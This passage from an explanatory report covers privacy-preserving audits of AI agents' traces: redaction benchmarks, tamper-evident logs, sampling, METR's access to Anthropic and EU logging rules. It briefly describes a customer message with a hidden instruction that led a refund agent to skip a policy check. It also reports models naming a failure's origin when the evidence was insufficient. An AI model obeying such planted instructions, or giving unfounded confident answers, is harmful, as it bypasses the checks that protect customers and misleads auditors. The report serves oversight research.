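- changed values
- another customer's records in place of the right ones
- a mixture of several customers' records.

The main test had 240 runs, 210 with a fault and 30 without. Xu and colleagues exported each run in 15 ways. A diagnostic program read the export and could change up to two settings in one stage of the workflow. The benchmark then reran the workflow with those changes and checked the output.

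In one run, the request was for customer A's 64 records, but the workflow returned 16 records belonging to customer B. The program detected the wrong customer and corrected the setting when it was given the raw trace, the comparison facts or the pseudonyms. Pattern-based redaction replaced both identities with placeholders, so the program couldn't determine whether they matched and changed nothing.

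To measure privacy, an identifier matcher compared each export with a list of 32 possible customers. It searched for their identifiers in several encodings and spellings. These are the results for eight of the 15 exports:

| Export | Correct outputs, of 210 faulty runs | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 runs | Customer directly exposed, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
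| pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| removal of named fields | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub, a redaction tool | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio, a redaction tool | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| pseudonyms scoped to one run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

In 20 of the 210 faulty runs, the output was correct even without a repair, so the program could fix at most 190.

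Pattern-based redaction failed in both respects. It removed the identities the program needed to compare, so the program missed all 60 faults involving other customers' records and 10 of the 30 faults with changed values. But it left customers' identifiers in other places, such as tool arguments, and in forms the patterns didn't cover, such as email addresses with the "@" written out.

The raw trace has a lower score for unique identification (65) than the redacted versions, but this doesn't mean raw traces are safer, because they exposed the customer in every run. A customer counted as uniquely identified only if nobody else on the list matched the trace equally well. Raw traces often contained other customers' identifiers too, which produced ties. Redaction removed many of these competing matches but left some information about the right customer, who was then the single best match. A person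 reading the raw trace could still identify the customer, because the request states which customer it is for.

The comparison facts included whether all, some or none of the records at each stage belonged to the requested customer. They also included how total amounts compared between stages, such as whether they were equal or differed by a factor of 100. A payment of 750,000 euros instead of 7,500, caused by confusing cents with euros, would appear as a factor of 100.

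### A second program that reads the same exports

The diagnostic program and the comparison facts were designed around the same types of fault, so good results were partly to be expected. Xu and colleagues therefore tested a second, independently written program on 48 further runs, 42 of them with faults. It produced the correct output for all 42 faulty runs when given raw traces or pseudonyms, for 39 when given comparison facts, and for 28 with either kind of redaction tested. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most two, and the comparison facts missed this limit by one run.

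In two of the three failures, the second program needed the character that separated the columns in a file, but no fact included it. In the third, the workflow had selected another customer's transactions, and there happened to be the same number of them. The facts showed that the number of transactions had stayed the same between two stages but their total had changed, which the program treated as a separate fault in the amounts. Two repairs then looked equally good, so the program chose neither. The pseudonymised trace still had transaction identifiers, which showed that these were different transactions.

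Human auditors could face the same problem. Comparison facts work well for questions the exporter anticipated, but they can leave out something another reader needs or suggest a false explanation. Pseudonymised traces let the reader make new comparisons, but they reveal more.

### Row counts and links between runs

None of the 15 exports removed every clue to the customer's identity. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how many records each of the 32 customers has. The exports included the number of records the workflow had selected, and in 97 of the 240 runs this number matched only the requested customer. The result was the same for all 15 exports, including the one that contained only metadata.

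A delivery firm could make a similar attack on the refund log. If the firm knows that only one shop had 64 parcels delivered last year, and the export shows that a look-up returned 64 orders, the firm can identify the shop.

Xu and colleagues then removed seven counters from the comparison-fact export, including row and byte counts. The attack no longer found any matches, and the original program still produced the correct output in all 210 faulty runs. They didn't repeat the test with the second program or check whether other attacks still worked on this version.

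Readers may also be able to tell that two runs concern the same customer without knowing who the customer is. Xu and colleagues measured this as the chance that two runs with the same customer and input data look more alike than two runs without this link. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the linked runs always look more alike.

| Workflow | Comparison facts | Pseudonyms scoped to one run | Pseudonyms shared by all runs |
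|---|---|---|---|
| file | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| reconciliation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| aggregation | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In one of the three workflows, scoped pseudonyms made runs easier to link than comparison facts did. The exports also contained plain file hashes, which can link runs because an unchanged file has the same hash in every run. The researchers didn't measure how much these hashes contributed, but they suggest testing hashes with a separate key for each run. The linked runs shared their input data, so the scores probably overstate how easily a reader could link two different requests from the same customer.

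### How far the results apply to audits

The main test used scripted workflows, with no language model choosing the steps. In a smaller test, a language model with 3 billion parameters ran the workflow 144 times. The results were similar. Comparison facts revealed all 36 faults involving other customers' records, and two kinds of redaction revealed none. When the researchers removed named fields and kept only the model's explanations, its tool calls and the responses, the customer's identity was still exposed in 127 of the 144 runs.

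The scores of zero for unique identification are specific to this benchmark. The exporter covered every format in which a customer's identifier could appear, and the matcher searched for the same formats. Real traces contain misspelled names and details like the shop opening in case 9, which neither tool would detect. Xu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who use language models or other outside information.

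The experiments measured whether a program could repair a fault, which is a different task from a compliance audit. A rerun shows whether a repair worked, but an auditor can't confirm a verdict this way. An audit is easier in one respect, because the auditor doesn't have to choose the right setting out of several. The results are encouraging for rules that compare identities or amounts, but they provide no evidence about rules that require judgement, such as a rule against misleading customers.

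### Fields that show where a failure began

After finding a violation, an auditor usually wants to know what caused it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a trace are needed to find the cause. They generated 312 artificial traces in which an agent had to update a ticket, a document or an order. In 216 of them, one component chose the wrong reference early on. Nothing failed at first, but a later step used that reference to look up a record and updated the wrong one, and a final check detected the error. Similarly, a refund agent might pick the wrong order number while reading a request, and the mistake might only show up after the payment.

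Five language models were tested on detecting failures and identifying the step where each began. With the full traces, they detected nearly every failure, and the share of origins they located ranged from 34% to 97%. Other versions of the traces kept fields such as tool names, status and the links between steps, but omitted what the agent had decided. With these, the models still detected nearly every failure but located at most 0.5% of the origins. In about 98% of cases, they identified the step where the damage appeared as the origin.

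The high detection rate depended on the final check recording an error. Case 8 has no such error because the payment went through normally, so an auditor would need a rule or a fact to compare it against in order to notice it.

Zhu and Pu then divided the fields into seven groups and removed different groups from 216 of the traces, 144 of them with faults.

| What the models saw | Origins located, lowest to highest of five models |
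|---|---|
| everything | 40–100% |
| everything except the agent's decision | 0% |
| everything except what each reference stood for | 9–66% |
| everything except tool inputs and changes of state | 81–100% |
| only names of components and steps, the decision, what references stood for, and the final check | 86–100% |
| the same without the names of components and steps | 6–62% |
| only tool inputs, changes of state, the final check and error status | 0% |

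Four of the seven groups were therefore about as useful as the complete trace, and for some models more useful. This supports smaller exports, as long as they contain the right fields. The "decision" was only the reference the agent had chosen, not a long piece of reasoning. An exporter could probably replace such references with scoped pseudonyms, though Zhu and Pu didn't test this.

The zero for traces without the decision is partly a result of the study's design. Zhu and Pu created the faulty traces in pairs that differed only in where the wrong choice happened, so removing the decision made the two traces identical, and the models could have guessed right at most half the time. Real failures may leave other clues, but they are also harder to analyse. On 218 public traces of real failures, the same models found the decisive step in 10% to 24% of cases with full traces, and in none after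 the content was redacted. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports a smaller loss on its own traces, from 30% to 17%, when an AI investigator saw neither the agents' inputs nor the metadata about the run.

Auditors who use language models to read a reduced export should also expect some unfounded answers. Zhu and Pu asked the models about the identical pairs and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed versions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5% of the time. Asking the models to first rule out alternative origins helped three of the five, but not DeepSeek or Qwen.

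Policy-check results may also be wrong, because an entry such as "policy check: passed" only records what the checking tool returned. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, introduced ten types of fault into five agent applications. In one type, a safety check let through a request that it should have blocked, and the trace recorded a pass. Models reading the traces almost never recognised this fault, and comparing the trace with a fault-free run didn't solve the problem. If the rule is simple enough, the exporter should apply it to the request again and report whether the two results agree.

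### A release form for each field

Different readers need different fields. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving developers detailed traces, while auditors should see the versions of the policy, model and software, the permissions the agent had, and any human overrides. A customer should see only the action that concerns them, the reason given for it and how to contest it.

For the refund agent's auditor, the findings on identification and diagnosis suggest these forms:

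| Field in the trace | Use in an audit | Main risk | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| run identifier | group the steps of a case | matching with other systems' logs | new random number |
| customer, order and account numbers | check that the agent used the right records | identification | pseudonym scoped to one run |
| tool name | test which steps happened | reveals suppliers | agreed activity name, such as "track delivery" |
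| start and end times | test the order of steps | linkage with bank or delivery records | order of steps, plus "check ended before payment began" |
| amounts | test limits and overpayments | identification; reveals the approval limit | "approval rule met" and "payment equals claim" |
| tool arguments | find wrong inputs | personal data | "days since delivery match the order record" |
| tool results | see what the agent acted on | personal data; business rules | result code from a fixed list |
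| customer's message | understand the request; find hidden instructions | identification through free text | fixed categories |
| instructions and policy text | establish which rules applied | vendor's and retailer's secrets | version number |
| agent's choice at each step | find where a failure began | know-how; personal data | code for the option, or a scoped pseudonym |
| written reasoning | look for the cause of a violation | free text; secrets | withhold, and review single cases on site |
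| approval | test human oversight | exposes employees | "approval covers this amount and recipient" |
| errors | separate failed checks from completed ones | error messages can quote data | error class |
| counts of rows or bytes | detect incomplete data | row-count attack | "counts agree between steps" |
| model and software versions | trace a change in behaviour | reveals the vendor | code that stays the same across runs |

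An export with every row of this table would probably be too detailed, because each extra fact, like each extra text category, leaves fewer cases that look alike. The exporter can check this before release by counting the cases that share each combination of facts.

The retailer could also release the evidence in two stages. The auditor would first receive a few comparison facts about every case, enough to find violations. For case 8 alone, the auditor would then receive a pseudonymised trace showing what the agent chose at each step. This fits the results of both benchmarks, since finding a failure takes much less information than explaining it. The customer in case 8 would have less protection than the others, which seems reasonable if the agent may have broken a rule in handling their request.

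### Telling the auditor what changed

An auditor who doesn't know how an export differs from the original may draw the wrong conclusions. *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing in Process Mining* proposes adding privacy metadata to the log, a list of the operations that the exporter applied, in order. Each entry has three parts: the type of operation, whether it applied to cases or events, and what it changed. There are seven types, including suppression (removing values), generalisation (making them less precise), substitution and cryptography. An export of the refund log might have these entries:

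| Step | Operation | Level | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suppression | event | amount |
| 2 | generalisation | event | time |
| 3 | cryptography | case | customer |

The auditor can see from this list that the activities and their order are original, so a missing policy check is a real finding. If the exporter had used PRETSA, which turned case 8 into a compliant case, the list would include the substitution of sequences, and the auditor would know not to use the log to test rules.

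The metadata can itself reveal sensitive information. If it showed that the exporter had removed employees' names from all approval steps, anyone who knew that the retailer has only one supervisor who approves refunds could fill in the name. *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing in Process Mining* therefore leaves out conditions such as "all approval steps". It places the list at the top of the log, because a note beside each changed event would show which events were sensitive. It also warns against unnecessary statistics. An attacker who read that only 10 of 1,000 events were changed would know that 99% of the log is original.

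Visible markers for withheld values create a similar risk, because they appear beside individual events. They are safest when the exporter withholds a whole column, since every row then has the same marker and nobody is singled out. If the retailer withholds values only in certain cases, the auditor can see from the markers where to ask questions, but every other reader can also see which cases are unusual.

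pkg.go.dev's *Redaction Processor* (2026) describes an OpenTelemetry component that removes every field not on a list of permitted fields. If the list is empty, it removes all fields. This is safer than searching for known patterns, because a field that nobody thought of stays out of the export. The component can add the names of the removed fields to each record, only their number, or nothing. In one example, a payment record keeps its description and email address and gains a note that the component removed "credit_card" and "internal_id". The documentation warns that naming the removed fields can leak information in some contexts.

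Neither system has an entry type for comparison facts. The exporter would have to document each fact separately, listing the rule it tests, the rule's version, the records used to compute it and the number of cases where the answer was "unknown". Without the version, an auditor couldn't tell whether "approval rule met: yes" referred to the limit in force on the day of the payment or to one the retailer introduced later.

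## Audits in which the log stays with the company

Once a retailer has exported a log, it can't take the copy back. If someone later finds a way to identify the customers in the log, or steals the auditor's files, the retailer can do little about it. The retailer can avoid this risk by keeping the log and letting the auditor query it, but the auditor then has to trust whoever holds the log.

### Sending the audit program to the log

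In the simplest arrangement, the auditor writes a program, and the retailer runs it on the full log and shares only the result. For the rule that a policy check must precede every payment, the result would be "9 payments, 1 without a check".

*PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) describes a process-mining system in which the log stays with its owner, although the aim was to keep it from an outside language model, not from an auditor. The model receives only a description of the log, with the column names, data types and some sample values. It writes the analysis code, and a checker confirms that the code uses only permitted libraries and can't read or write files on its own. The code then runs on the log owner's computer. In a demonstration on a log of Dutch loan applications, the model wrote working code for all five questions the researchers asked.

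The results can still contain private data. PMAx passes small result tables to the language model in full and summarises only the larger ones. A program that selected only case 8 would produce a small table, so the model would receive it in full. A check for forbidden libraries wouldn't stop such a program, so the retailer would have to approve the form of the results as well as the code, for example by allowing only counts.

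Even counts can reveal a secret if the auditor can keep asking questions. In a large log, 14 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to find an approval limit between 0 and 10,000 euros to the nearest euro. The company and the auditor can prevent this by agreeing on a fixed program before the audit starts, but the auditor then can't follow up on a surprising result.

### A shared count from two private logs

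Sometimes no single firm holds the whole log. Suppose the retailer records the agent's requests, look-ups, policy checks, approvals and messages, while a payment provider records the payments. Neither firm wants to show its log to the other. The auditor wants to know how often a payment (P) came directly after a look-up (L), which may indicate a skipped check.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Inter-Organizational Process Mining*, used it to build a directly-follows graph from two firms' logs. Their system needs three computers, called nodes. Each firm runs one, and an outside party runs the third. A simplified version of the calculation for the arrow from L to P goes like this:

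1. The firms tell each other how many activities there are and how many events the longest case has. Each firm adds dummy events to its shorter cases so that their length reveals nothing. It also turns every activity into a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows the type of step.
2. Each firm splits every number into three random-looking shares and sends one to each node. If the nodes count only up to 999 and then start again at 0, the number 1 could become 412, 955 and 634. These add up to 2,001, which counts as 1. Any two of the shares could belong to any number.
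3. The nodes sort the combined events by case and time, using a method that works on shares. No node sees an identifier or a time.
4. For every event and the one after it, the nodes calculate three answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and multiply them.
5. The nodes add up the products and put together their shares of the total. Only this total becomes visible.

Around case 8, the fourth step looks like this, though no node could read the table:

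| Neighbouring events | Same case? | First is L? | Second is P? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and L of case 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L and P of case 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P and M of case 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M of case 8 and R of case 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the dummy events, the ten refund cases have 54 events, which form 53 pairs of neighbours. Nine of these pairs join the end of one case to the start of the next, so the "same case" answer removes them. One of the remaining 44 pairs goes from L to P, so the auditor learns the number 1.

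That number reveals as much as it would in any other directly-follows graph, because the method protects the logs but not the result. Elkoumy and colleagues suggest adding noise to the result as a later improvement. The firms also learn how many cases each log contains.

Both firms have to use the same case identifiers, and their clocks have to agree. In case 8, the payment came five seconds after the look-up. If the provider's clock ran six seconds slow, the nodes would place the payment before the look-up, and the arrow from L to P would disappear.

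### The cost of computing on shares

Nodes can add shares without communicating, but they must exchange messages for every round of multiplications. Elkoumy and colleagues measured the running time and the amount of data sent on three servers with 192 GB of memory each, connected by a fast local network. They took three logs, each from a single organisation and with between 6,660 and 561,470 events, and divided the activities between two imaginary firms. Dividing the events into more groups, which the servers could sort in parallel, reduced both measures.

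They concluded that the method is fast enough for practical use on small and medium-sized logs with short cases. It is too slow for interactive analysis, where an analyst expects an answer within seconds. They also write that it can't handle logs with thousands of cases, which is puzzling because their largest test log had 150,370 cases.

Agents' logs would probably take more computation. The work of building the graph grows with the square of the number of activities, so an agent with 46 tools would require about 59 times as much work per event as the refund agent, which has six activities. Dummy events add more work when cases vary in length. The log of traffic fines averages 3.7 events per case, but its longest case has 20, and padding every case to that length would turn 561,470 events into about 3 million. An auditor who needs only one count, such as the number of arrows from L to P,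 could avoid most of the work of building the graph but would still have to process the dummy events.

### A log owner who may not be honest

A company that mines its own log to speed up its work has no reason to falsify it, and process-mining research mostly assumes that the log's owner is honest. *Process Mining on Distributed Data Sources* (Weisenseel, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes analysing data where it arises to prevent misuse, but lists which attackers to plan for as an open question.

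The owner of a log might falsify it before an audit. The retailer could delete case 8 before running the auditor's program, which would then correctly report that the log contains eight payments, all of them checked. A multi-party computation would also accept the false log. But the payment provider would still have a record of a 2,000-euro payment with no matching request in the log, and the two firms could together count such payments.

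A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. Each new hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

hashᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes the payment in case 8, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But the retailer could recalculate all the later hashes too, so a chain that only the retailer holds proves little. The retailer therefore has to give the newest hash to an outsider soon after recording the events. This is called a commitment, because it fixes the contents of the log without revealing them.

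Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built such a system for AI agents (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). It records what action the agent proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a human approved, what was executed and what changed as a result. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree, combining the events' hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. It then combines this root with the previous one and publishes the result on a public blockchain. To prove that an event belongs to a batch, the retailer shows the auditor the event's record, seven hashes from the tree and the previous root. The auditor can then recalculate the published value without seeing the other 99 events.

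They made changes at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events and counted how many the system detected:

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit or delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| keep two versions for different readers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event, because no later record depends on it. The full system took about 0.05 milliseconds per event, and each event occupied 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on one of the cheaper blockchain networks. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if the auditor and the retailer already know each other.

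A commitment proves that nobody has changed the log since the retailer made the commitment, but it doesn't prove that the log was complete or that its records were true. If the agent makes a payment through a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the log won't include it. The retailer's software could also write "policy check passed" when no check took place.

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over the agent's computer at some point, so everything recorded before then is genuine. But a dishonest retailer controls the computer from the beginning. With one event per second and batches of 100, the retailer has up to 100 seconds to alter a record before the root goes out, and a program could do this automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest special hardware that would let outsiders confirm which recording software is running, but they haven't built this. A comparison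 with the bank's total is still a better test for missing payments.

Even so, commitments prevent the falsifications companies are most likely to attempt. When the agent paid the refund in case 8, the retailer probably didn't know anything was wrong. It would have a motive to change the record after the customer complained or the auditor asked about the case, and by then the root would be public.

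Few companies seem to have records this good. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments where people can reliably trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

### A fixed program for sealed traces

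Commitments also make it safer to run an audit program at the company. The retailer and the auditor agree on the program, the retailer commits to its traces, and the program then runs on exactly those traces. This prevents the auditor from adding questions about business secrets and the retailer from changing its traces after seeing the result.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed program that checks whether an agent's statements belong to the run and the source they cite. For each statement, the agent's software writes a receipt that links the exact words, the cited passage, the version of the source and the steps that came before. If the refund agent told a customer that the policy allows refunds within 30 days, the receipt would point to that sentence in the version of the policy that the agent had read. The program later recalculates the hashes and checks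 that all the parts still match.

The researchers simulated 1,280 attacks by swapping valid parts between receipts, for example by attaching a statement to evidence from a different run. The program detected 1,275 of the attacks. It detected 99% of the statements moved to the wrong evidence, while separate checks of the citation and the trace detected only 18% of these.

But in another test, the program accepted all 16 misleading statements. Its simplest rule treats a statement as supported if at least half of its words occur in the cited passage. "Refunds above 5,000 euros need no approval" would therefore pass even if the policy requires it. A stricter rule that checks for contradictions still accepted 7% of the unsupported statements in a larger test. Hu and colleagues therefore report separately whether a record is intact and whether the evidence supports the statement. They also assume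 that the recording software records events faithfully.

### Opening a random sample

The auditor has to read the text to check some rules. For example, no simple program can reliably tell whether the agent's closing message misled a customer. But the auditor doesn't need to read every message.

The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key. It derives the keys in two stages, using a standard function called HKDF:

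batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

The retailer can give the auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't calculate the other keys from them. This allows tiered access, in which the public might see only the published roots, a routine auditor might see the tool names and times, and an investigator might see the full contents of selected events. Anyone who obtains a batch key, for instance through a court order, can open the whole batch. The routine auditor's access also carries a privacy risk, since in the sepsis log an attacker who knew four events with exact times could single out every patient.

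The formula that gave the number of test runs for the calculator agents also works for random samples. If 1% of cases break a rule, 300 random cases include at least one violation with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a log of 10,000 refunds, the other 9,700 could stay sealed. Rarer violations are much harder to find:

| Violations among 10,000 cases | Chance that 300 random cases include one | Cases to read for a 95% chance |
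|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | about 290 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

These figures assume that the reader recognises every violation and that the retailer commits to the log before the auditor draws the sample. If the sample came first, the retailer could replace the chosen cases. If the retailer says it has lost the key to a chosen case, the auditor should count that case as a violation, because otherwise the retailer could hide violations by claiming to have lost their keys.

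A sample without violations suggests that the agent breaks the rule in less than 1% of cases. Among 100,000 refunds, there could still be hundreds of violations. This may be good enough for many rules about small refunds.

Sampling doesn't work for one-off incidents. If the agent once sent a customer's payment details to an outsider, the auditor would have to open nearly the whole log to be reasonably sure of finding it. Usually, either someone has to report the incident, such as a customer who complains, or a program has to test every case for that type of breach. The retailer can then open that case in full.

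### What METR saw at Anthropic

A company can also let a vetted auditor read the full log, either on the company's own systems or in a controlled room, and limit what the auditor takes away. The auditor can read the customer's original message and see that it contained an instruction to skip the policy check. A recent example concerns an AI developer's internal research data, not agent traces, but it raises the same question of who may see the evidence.

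In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks, now had "employee-like access" to Anthropic's information. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the information relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions.

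METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it was given, including training metrics, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

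Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter terms, under which Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had less to reveal. Companies that give auditors more access may well insist on more redactions.

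An auditor given access on a company's terms can still disagree with the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders couldn't check the redacted evidence. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

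An auditor who holds confidential material also becomes a target. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In May, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. If auditors read traces only on the company's systems, attackers have less to steal from the auditors.

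### Open evidence or trusted readers

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that more people should see the evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. According to the essay, research on how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage, with no settled ways to measure the risk. Companies also don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An auditor's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements that others can't examine. An anonymised release would let other experts look for mistakes, including the auditor's.

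Controlled access preserves evidence that anonymisation can destroy. Grouping made the unchecked payment in case 8 look checked, and rewriting a customer's message could remove the hidden instruction that explained the payment. A public release is also permanent, while methods of identifying people keep improving. Giving an auditor full access avoids these problems, but the public then has to trust that the auditor is competent, independent and free to report. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Those requirements help with competence and independence, but Anthropic also had the power to decide which evidence METR could publish.

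Cotra's argument is weaker for simple rules, because anyone can understand whether a policy check came before a payment. The retailer could publish comparison facts for every case, and the auditor could verify them against the committed log. The public would need to trust the auditor only for that verification.

The argument is much stronger for questions on which two honest readers may disagree, such as whether an agent misled its customers. A second auditor could read the same sealed sample without knowing the first auditor's verdicts, and both could publish how often they agreed. This would test the first auditor's judgement without releasing any messages. A parliamentary committee, or an authority with a legal right to the records, could also read the evidence in confidence.

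## Legal duties to keep logs and legal tests of anonymity

An auditor invited by a company sees only what the company agrees to show. Authorities can sometimes demand more, and the law may require the company to keep records. In the European Union, the AI Act requires this for some agents, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what data about people a company may keep and share.

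### Which agents must keep logs

The AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Neither annex covers the refund agent or most agents that write code, search the web or answer customers.

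The logging duty depends on what a system is used for, not how freely it acts. It covers a simple program that ranks job applicants but may not cover an agent that orders stock worth millions of euros. A retailer could also become subject to the duty without changing its refund agent. If it used a second AI system to judge its supervisors by how quickly they approve refunds, that system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers the evaluation of workers.

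High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, events the provider needs to monitor the system after the sale, and events the deployer needs to monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

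These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

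Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Companies update agents often, so the exemption may be short-lived, but that depends largely on whether switching to a new language model counts as a significant change in design.

### How long to keep logs and who may demand them

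*Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, gives six months as the minimum time that deployers must keep logs. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the same minimum for both providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26). Each must keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If a vendor runs an agent on its own servers, the deployer may hold little more than the results, so a deployer that wants a full trace for its auditor should secure access in the contract.

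The 2024 text also requires providers to give authorities access to these logs on a reasoned request. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Omnibus makes the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, responsible for providers that build both the model and the system based on it, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy data and order a company to keep whatever they need to assess compliance. The office can also appoint outside auditors to help. These articles give no such powers to private auditors or dissatisfied customers.

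In return, authorities must keep the information they receive confidential. Article 78 of the 2024 text requires them to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. Companies under investigation can see the AI Office's file on negotiated terms that protect other firms' business secrets, but the AI Office may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. These rules limit who else can see a company's secrets, but they don't entitle the company to withhold them from the authority.

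### Standards and guidance on what to record

Article 12 doesn't specify what most logs must contain, and technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. OpenTelemetry's conventions provide field names for agents' traces, but following them doesn't show that a log complies with the Act.

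*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough when people and AI systems work together. Failures often come from unclear roles, poor delegation or nominal oversight. In case 7 of the refund log, activity A records that a supervisor approved 7,500 euros after 29 minutes, but not what the supervisor saw or whether they read it. The paper's conclusion that such logs fail Article 12 is an interpretation, since the article doesn't name the missing fields, but an auditor would need them to test human oversight.

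The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), goes into more detail. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and binds nobody. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The work is divided as follows:

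- Developers of agents build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts.
- Whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent with each other.

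This is much more than an event log contains. The report acknowledges that the logs become a target for attackers because they can hold sensitive inputs. The principle calls for a full record that "authorised" people can read, which is compatible with giving everyone else a reduced copy.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering, so a company could comply with its wording and still be able to rewrite the log. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate what the EU's law requires when they describe regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions.

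For auditability, the companion report cites the EU's Act, Chinese frameworks and OECD principles, but no American rule. In the closest American work it describes, NIST and its centres are examining how to establish which agent acted and with whose authority. This work could improve audit records, but it does not create a legal duty to keep them. Sector-specific rules can still apply. For example, the federal security rule for health data requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information.

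### The GDPR's test of anonymity

The GDPR covers logs that identify people, whether or not the AI Act applies, but not anonymous data. According to the explanation in Recital 26, data is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering factors such as cost, time and available technology.

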